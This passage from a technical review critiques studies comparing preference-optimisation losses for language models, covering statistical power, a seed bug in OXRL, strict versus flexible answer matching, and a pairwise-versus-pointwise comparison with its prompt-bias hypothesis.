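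None of the models trained on competition problems, so the MATH result shows only that training on school mathematics produced no differences between the losses that carried over to competition problems. The losses might still differ if the models trained on MATH itself. Li also reports that SimPO rises to second place on MATH and SGRPO falls to fourth, but each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the order is close to arbitrary.

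SFT's lead over DPO in the smaller models could also come from the training data as well as the loss, because SFT imitated the dataset's correct solutions while the preference methods learned from the model's own answers.

### Twenty DPO variants

For the second conclusion, Li trained DPO and 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five seeds each. The table gives some of the results. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published means and standard deviations, without correcting for the number of comparisons.

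| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | +1.3 to +6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | +0.8 to +6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | −0.2 to +5.4 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | −0.5 to +5.3 | 0.093 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | −2.5 to +3.9 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – | – |
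| β-DPO | 45.8 | 4.3 | −4.0 | −9.3 to +1.3 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | −14.4 to −1.8 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but false positives become more likely as the number of tests grows. If all 19 alternatives were as good as DPO and the tests were independent, at least one would pass by chance 62% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/19 = 0.0026, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. SimPO's deficit passes this stricter test, but ORPO's gain of 4.1 points and the other differences do not.

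Failing the test is not evidence that ORPO and DPO perform equally well. With a standard deviation of 2.2 points between seeds and five runs of each method, the standard error of a difference is 2.2 × √(2/5) = 1.4 points. To pass the corrected threshold, a difference must be about 4.3 standard errors, or 6 points. A method would need a true advantage of about 7.5 points to have an 80% chance of passing, and few papers on new losses have claimed an advantage that large.

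Li states that the design has 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point, or an effect of 0.8 standard deviations. With five runs per method, the power to detect that effect is actually about 20% without the correction and about 2% with it. The study was therefore unlikely to detect the small improvements it reports as absent.

Li also estimates that the loss function accounts for about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size. The 20 means span 15.7 points, or 8.1 if SimPO and AlphaPO are excluded. Part of that span is due to chance, but the data don't support an estimate as low as 1 point.

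The hyperparameters are another weakness. Li used default settings instead of tuning each variant, to reflect how practitioners work. For SimPO, the listed settings are β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, so γ/β is 5, compared with at most 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' settings. At a ratio of 5, a pair's weight in the gradient would fall to one half only when the chosen response's tokens were typically about 150 times as likely as the rejected one's. Hardly any pair would reach that point, so SimPO kept pushing all pairs apart with nearly equal strength. The only significant result in the comparison therefore concerns SimPO with settings that Meng and colleagues would not recommend.

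### The seed bug

Li discovered during the study that changing the seed had not changed the training. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the data, uses seed 0 by default, and the OXRL code did not change this. The models also started from identical pretrained weights, so there was no other source of randomness. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

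Repeated copies of one run make the variance look like zero, so any difference looks certain. IPO scored 52.39% in the original runs, 1.2 points more than DPO. In a test on three identical copies of each run, this gap would look infinitely significant, though it is only 16 problems.

After fixing the bug, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, so the original runs had scored high by chance. The order of the methods did not change. But the table of main results still gives standard deviations of 0.0 for several methods at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. These zeros come from the bug and do not measure how stable the methods are.

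The new standard deviations are too small as well, because Li divided by the number of runs instead of that number minus one. At 3 billion parameters, DPO scored 16.45% and 12.43% in two runs. Li gives a standard deviation of 2.0 points, but the usual estimate is 2.8.

It is also unclear how far the bug affected the 20 variants. According to an appendix, 12 of them had exactly the same final loss for all five seeds, which suggests that their runs were copies. Yet every variant's accuracy has a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points. The models always chose the most likely token in this test, so identical models should have given identical answers. Unless the losses and accuracies came from different sets of runs, at least some of the reported variation has a source other than training, and the p-values do not measure what they should.

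### Strict and flexible answer matching

The accuracy scores also depend on how the evaluation software extracts the answer. In the usual software for GSM8K, strict matching accepts a number only after a fixed marker, while flexible matching takes the last number in the response. Li's main results use strict matching.

| Model | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 10.7 | 62.9 |
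| 3B, SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the right number for at least 52% of the problems without using the required format. SFT raised the model's accuracy by 7 points and DPO by 6 under strict matching, but under flexible matching SFT lowered it by 19 points and DPO by 20. Reporting only the strict scores would therefore make harmful training look like a modest success. The low strict score also explains why accuracy in the main table drops between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and it inflates the apparent gain from 3 to 7 billion.

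At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first of five under strict matching but fourth under flexible matching. Li attributes its high strict score to excellent formatting. A simpler explanation for the 4.9-point gap between the two scores is that SimPO often gave the right answer after the marker and then kept writing, so the last number in the response was a different one. Even under strict matching, SimPO leads DPO by only 2.0 points, and the limited number of test problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point.

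SimPO improved greatly relative to SFT between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, under either matching method. Li attributes this to model size, because low-rank and full training gave similar results at 3 billion. That control is useful, but the scores at 3 billion are so low that the similarity may not hold for the larger model.

### What a sound report contains

A claim about a loss should be tested with several **training seeds**, because a single run shows only how one trained model performs. Researchers should check that different seeds produce different models. This check takes a minute and would have exposed the bug in OXRL. They should also state whether a standard deviation describes variation between training runs or between test prompts. Many published error bars cover only variation between prompts, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

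**Paired tests** compare two models' results on each prompt. Suppose the models solve 80% and 82% of the same 1,319 problems. If a researcher treats the scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, and the gap could easily be chance. But suppose the better model alone solves 5% of the problems and the other alone solves 3%. A paired test uses only these disagreements to measure the gap, and the standard error falls to 0.8 points, so the same gap is now 2.6 standard errors.

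A paired test on prompts can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that its loss is better, because results also vary between training runs. To account for variation in both prompts and runs, a researcher can use the bootstrap, which recalculates the difference between the models thousands of times on random resamples of the data. Each resample should draw training runs as well as prompts, and keep both models' answers to a prompt together. If a judge's scores have been corrected with human labels, Fiedler recommends resampling those labels too.

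**Correction for multiple comparisons** should count every method the researchers tried, including any they left out of the paper. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and rejects at least as many false hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/19, the next with 0.05/18 (about 0.0028), and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. Holm's method would not change the results in OXRL, because ORPO's p-value of 0.013 is still above 0.0028. A better next step would be to train ORPO and DPO again with new seeds and test only that pair, which needs no correction.

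The report should also give an **effect size with an interval**: the difference in points and the range of values compatible with the data. "No significant difference" could describe KTO's interval of −2.5 to +3.9 or one of −0.2 to +0.2, and only the second would justify treating two losses as equal. With OXRL's variation between seeds, an interval of ±1 point would take about 38 runs of each loss. For DPO, at 20 minutes per run, 38 runs would take about 13 hours on one GPU.

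## Pairwise against pointwise losses under one protocol

Li ran OXRL's 20 variants with default settings, so a low score can come from either the loss or the settings. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead tuned each of eight methods to test whether a pairwise loss, which compares two responses, trains a better model than a pointwise loss, which judges each response separately. The pairwise methods are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The researchers class APO-zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT as pointwise. The study first appeared in February 2025 and is part of the ICML 2026 programme.

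All eight methods learn from the same fixed preference pairs. But ORPO and ASFT normally combine SFT and preference training in one run, and their preference terms have no β. The researchers removed both differences before comparing losses.

### From one stage to two

The researchers converted ORPO and ASFT by deleting the SFT term from each loss and running SFT as a separate stage first. They tested the change on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback's chosen responses for SFT and its pairs for preference training. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

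| Starting point | Loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Preference term and SFT term | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| After SFT | Preference term and SFT term | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| After SFT | Preference term only | 24.1 | 16.4 |

SFT alone scored 6.7% and DPO after SFT scored 23.4%, so the two-stage version of ORPO is about as good as DPO. Adding an SFT stage while keeping the SFT term (middle row) helped neither method, but then dropping the term raised ORPO by 10.7 points and ASFT by 5.0. The search over λ, the weight of the preference term, also favoured giving the SFT term less relative weight. The best of the four values was the largest, 1, and dropping the SFT term is equivalent to making λ infinitely large. A one-stage run with λ above 1 might therefore have closed part of the gap.

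Meng and colleagues found that ORPO with its SFT term works better after an SFT stage, which seems to contradict the middle row. But their SFT stage used UltraChat, so it taught the model something the SFT term did not. Here the stage and the term train the model on the same responses.

Because SFT was a separate stage for every method, the researchers could also test how much of it each method needs. They fine-tuned models on different fractions of UltraChat's 208,000 conversations and then applied each preference method. Performance levelled off at about 10% of the data, or about 21,000 conversations, where the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data performance. The claim that 5–10% is enough may therefore not hold for a dataset of 5,000 examples.

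The ranking also depended on the amount of SFT. With SFT on 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and IPO did best, and at 3% ASFT beat both ORPO and SimPO. The pairwise methods led as a group only above 5%. The researchers reused the settings they had found for fully fine-tuned models, so some methods might do better with little SFT than these runs suggest.

### A common β

The second change multiplies the log-odds in ORPO and ASFT by β, as DPO does with the log-ratio. This matters most for ASFT. When a rejected response's log-odds have fallen to −5, plain ASFT pushes them down with a strength of only 0.007, compared with an upward push of 0.5 for a chosen response with log-odds of 0. With β = 0.001, both pushes have a strength of about 0.5β, so the model keeps learning from the rejected response.

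On TL;DR summaries, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. On UltraFeedback with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO. Without β, ASFT would have won about 44% of the TL;DR comparisons, not far above the SFT model's 36%, and the pointwise group would have looked much worse than it is.

The researchers then tried at least six values of β for each method and, for most methods, four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days. The table gives the best β in each setting. The TL;DR and 3B columns are for Llama 3.2 3B, the 8B column for Llama 3.1 8B, and the mathematics columns for Qwen 2.5.

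| Method | TL;DR, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B | UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| ORPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| APO-zero | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
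| NCA | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| ASFT | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The best values of β run from 0.00001 to 20, a factor of two million. Much of this range comes from the different scales of the scores, but the best β also varies within a method. For ORPO, it is 0.7 on Mistral and 0.001 on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. DPO's common default of 0.1 was best in only one of the six settings.

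The search was at least as large for the pointwise methods as for the pairwise ones. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, DPO and IPO each had 18 combinations of β and learning rate, SimPO had 7 and ORPO had 24, while the pointwise methods had between 24 and 36. The reported AlpacaEval 2 score is the highest in each grid, so the pointwise methods generally had more chances of a lucky result.

The range of learning rates tried is a bigger worry, because in the same setting DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate and APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at the lowest. A wider search might improve either group. It might also raise some scores in mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, where NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest β tried and SimPO at the highest.

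### Results by setting

The table gives each method's result with its best settings. The TL;DR column is a win rate judged by GPT-4o on 500 validation examples, and the UltraFeedback columns are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, except for the one marked Arena-Hard. The mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Method | Loss type | TL;DR, 3B | UltraFeedback, 3B | UltraFeedback, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
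|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
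| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On TL;DR, every method except ASFT won between 90% and 93% of comparisons. APO-zero, a pointwise method, came first, but with 500 examples each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of these seven methods is close to arbitrary. Win rates this high also leave little room for one loss to beat another.

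On UltraFeedback with the 3-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rates differed by at most 1.1 points, about twice the standard error of a single score. The pairwise methods did slightly better on some other measures.

On UltraFeedback with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method scores higher than every pointwise method. The lowest pairwise score is 26.8% and the highest pointwise score is 23.2%, with standard errors of about 0.8 points. Averaging each method's three best settings still leaves a gap, with a lowest pairwise average of 25.7% and a highest pointwise average of 22.8%, so one lucky setting can't explain the difference.

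With Mistral 7B, the groups separated in the same way on both AlpacaEval 2 measures and on Arena-Hard, though they were sometimes close. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 23.1% and Cal-DPO's was 22.5%. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 22.3%, IPO 15.9% and Cal-DPO 12.7%, so the gap between the pairwise methods SimPO and IPO was twice the gap between IPO and Cal-DPO.

The mathematics experiments need no judge. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the pairwise and pointwise groups perform comparably at 7 billion parameters and separate clearly at 14 billion. The averages support a weaker version of this conclusion, with the pairwise group leading by 0.8 points at 7 billion and 1.5 at 14 billion. The gap depends more on the benchmark than on model size. On the school problems of GSM8K, the larger model shows almost no gap between the groups, and Cal-DPO scores highest. On MATH500, which is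 harder, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one at both sizes, by an average of 2.0 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger.

The mathematics scores come with standard deviations over four random seeds. The untrained model also has a standard deviation, so the seeds apparently vary the sampling of answers and not the training. If so, these deviations don't include the variation between training runs.

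### The permutation test

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the groups differ by more than chance. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight methods "pairwise" and the other four "pointwise". For each labelling, the test calculates the difference between the two group averages. The p-value is the share of labellings in which this difference is at least as large as in the real one.

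| Benchmark | 3B difference | 3B p-value | 8B difference | 8B p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.49 | 0.057 | 5.13 | 0.014 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 1.51 | 0.014 | 7.36 | 0.014 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.40 | 0.014 | 4.85 | 0.014 |
| MT-Bench | 0.01 | 0.443 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

If every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, the real grouping has the largest difference of all 70 groupings, and the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This is the lowest possible p-value, however large the gap, so gaps of 1.5 points at 3 billion parameters and 7.4 points at 8 billion have the same p-value. The table also shows that the smaller model's results lean towards pairwise losses, with every pairwise method ahead of every pointwise one on two of the four benchmarks.

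In the same test on the mathematics averages at 7 billion parameters, only 3 of the 70 groupings have a difference as large as the real one (p = 0.043). The test therefore detects a difference, so the claim that the groups perform comparably at that size depends on the difference being small.

The 8 p-values in the table are not independent evidence, because all four benchmarks at each model size use the same eight trained models. A Bonferroni correction for 8 tests would require a p-value below 0.006, which is impossible with four methods per group. Five methods per group would be enough, since they allow 252 groupings and therefore a minimum p-value of 0.004.

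The test also has a more basic limit because it treats the methods as interchangeable apart from their group. Each method has its own score, treatment of length and search range, and four methods are too few for these differences to average out. Length normalisation, at least, seems unimportant here, since on the 8-billion-parameter model the methods that normalise (SimPO and ORPO) average 28.0% and those that don't (DPO and IPO) average 27.5%.

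### Pairs of losses with the same score

The eight-method comparison includes one well-matched pair, ORPO and ASFT. After the conversion, both have the same log-odds score, length normalisation and kind of β, so they differ only in the loss. ORPO leads ASFT by 7.4 points on the 8-billion-parameter model, more than the difference between the group averages.

For mathematics, the researchers created two more matched pairs by putting each of two scores into both a pairwise and a pointwise logistic loss. The scores were AlphaPO's score and f-DPO's forward-KL score, which reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty.

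| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL (f-DPO) | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss does better in all six comparisons, and its lead is larger for the larger model each time. These comparisons are better evidence than the permutation test that the loss has an effect, because nothing else in the objective changes. The 2.4-point lead for AlphaPO at 14 billion parameters is the least secure, because the pointwise version did best at the lowest α and β tried for that model, and a wider search might have improved it.

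### The prompt-bias explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity. They define a prompt's bias as the average score of its responses in the dataset. As in the constant-shift test, adding the same amount to all these scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so pointwise training also raises or lowers the bias.

Suppose a chosen response has a score of 3 and a rejected one has a score of 1, so the pair is already ranked correctly by a wide margin. A pairwise logistic loss pushes the two scores apart, with a gradient of magnitude 0.12 on each. The pointwise version barely raises the chosen score, with a gradient of magnitude 0.05, but lowers the rejected score with one of 0.73, because it treats a positive score for a bad response as an error. According to the hypothesis, corrections like this use up capacity that the model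 needs for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

The size of the effect should then depend on how hard the task is for the model. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity to both remove the bias and rank the pairs. If the task is very hard, it can't do much of either. Removing the bias makes ranking worse only on tasks of medium difficulty, which is where Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the pairwise advantage as greatest.

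### The toy experiment

To test this mechanism in isolation, the researchers trained tiny networks on 2,000 artificial examples. Each example had a prompt x, which was a random number between 0 and 1, and two responses with random quality scores. The researchers subtracted the average of the two scores from both. In the biased version, they then added 0.9 to both scores if x was below 0.5. The response with the higher score was almost always chosen.

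For example, qualities of 0.8 and 0.4 become scores of 0.2 and −0.2, which stay the same if x is 0.7 but become 1.1 and 0.7 if x is 0.3. A network that gives higher outputs to higher scores ranks both pairs correctly, which is all that a pairwise loss requires. A pointwise loss also requires the network to treat a score of 0.7 as bad and a score of 0.2 as good, so the network has to learn the jump at x = 0.5.

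The researchers varied the network's capacity from one to eight hidden units and averaged the results over 1,000 seeds. They measured ranking accuracy and the intraclass correlation, which shows how much of the variation in the network's outputs lies between prompts:

ICC = 2 · (variance of the prompt averages)/(variance of all outputs) − 1

The ICC is −1 if all the variation is between responses to the same prompt and 1 if it is all between prompts. If the outputs were equal to the four scores in the example, the ICC would be 0.67, and removing the added 0.9 would lower it to −1.

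On unbiased data, every loss achieved the same accuracy. On biased data, the pointwise losses reduced the ICC more than the pairwise losses did, as the hypothesis predicts. With one hidden unit, the accuracies overlapped. With three, the pairwise losses were clearly more accurate, and with more than four, the methods reached similar accuracy. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare these three cases to UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter model, UltraFeedback with an 8-billion-parameter model, and TL;DR, respectively.

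### What remains hypothesis

The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can occur, but its data are built so that a prompt's average score is useless for ranking. In a real dataset, that average may carry information, for instance when both responses to a prompt are bad. The researchers leave open whether removing prompt bias helps. The experiment also measures ranking accuracy, which had almost no correlation with win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' study of overoptimisation.

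The language models also provide some evidence for the first half of the explanation, that pointwise losses reduce differences between prompts. On UltraFeedback at 8 billion parameters, the ICC of the trained policies was higher for the pairwise methods, but the results were mixed in the two settings with the 3-billion-parameter model. These results don't show that the reduction lowers the win rate. Researchers could test that by subtracting each prompt's average score inside a pointwise loss and checking whether the win-rate gap closes.

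The capacity argument is also hard to refute in its present form. Nobody has measured how difficult these tasks are relative to the models' capacity, so the absence of a gap can mean that a task was too easy or too hard. A more testable prediction would be that the gap on UltraFeedback disappears for a large enough model. The study trained its largest model, with 14 billion parameters, only on mathematics, where the gap was still growing.

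The best values of β are another difficulty for this explanation, because they were so small that a pointwise loss behaves almost like a pairwise one. With APO-zero's best β on the 8-billion-parameter model, even if the log-ratios were −50 for the chosen response and −150 for the rejected one, the strength of the push on each response would differ by only 4%. The explanation works only if the log-ratios are in the hundreds or a small imbalance adds up over many updates.

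The tuned losses also differ in how much their gradients shrink as the model learns to separate a pair. Suppose training has raised the chosen response's log-ratio to 50 and lowered the rejected one's to −50. With the best β for the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO's gradient on the pair has fallen to 85% of its initial size and IPO's to 80%, while those of APO-zero, NCA and Cal-DPO are still at 97% to 99%. The pairwise methods may therefore do better because their gradients shrink more on pairs that the model already separates well, rather than because they depend only on the difference between scores. The study did not include a hinge loss with a small β, which could help decide between these explanations because it is pairwise but its gradient stays constant until the margin is large.

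### The reach of the result

Cal-DPO is hard to assign to either group because its loss contains a pairwise term. If it counts as pairwise, the gap on the 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 5.1 to 4.4 points, and the p-value of the permutation test becomes 2/56, or 0.036. The result still holds, but the groups now overlap slightly because NCA (23.21%) is just ahead of Cal-DPO (23.19%).

The comparison covers only fixed preference pairs. Gorbatovski and colleagues say their conclusions may not apply to online training, and they exclude listwise losses because these need a different kind of data. They also leave out KTO, though APO-zero is a close substitute for it on paired data. They do not test unpaired ratings, where pointwise losses are most useful.

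Two other controlled comparisons give partial support. Liu and colleagues also found that pointwise losses performed much worse than pairwise ones, though they used a single β for every loss. In OXRL, Li found that KTO scored 2.1 points above DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points below it at 7 billion. This is consistent with a pairwise advantage that appears only in larger models, but those runs used default settings and some had only one effective seed.

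For a developer with existing preference pairs and a model of about 8 billion parameters, these results favour a pairwise loss but give little reason to prefer one of the four over another. A new pointwise method tested on such pairs should be compared with at least one tuned pairwise baseline that uses the same score. ORPO is such a baseline for ASFT.
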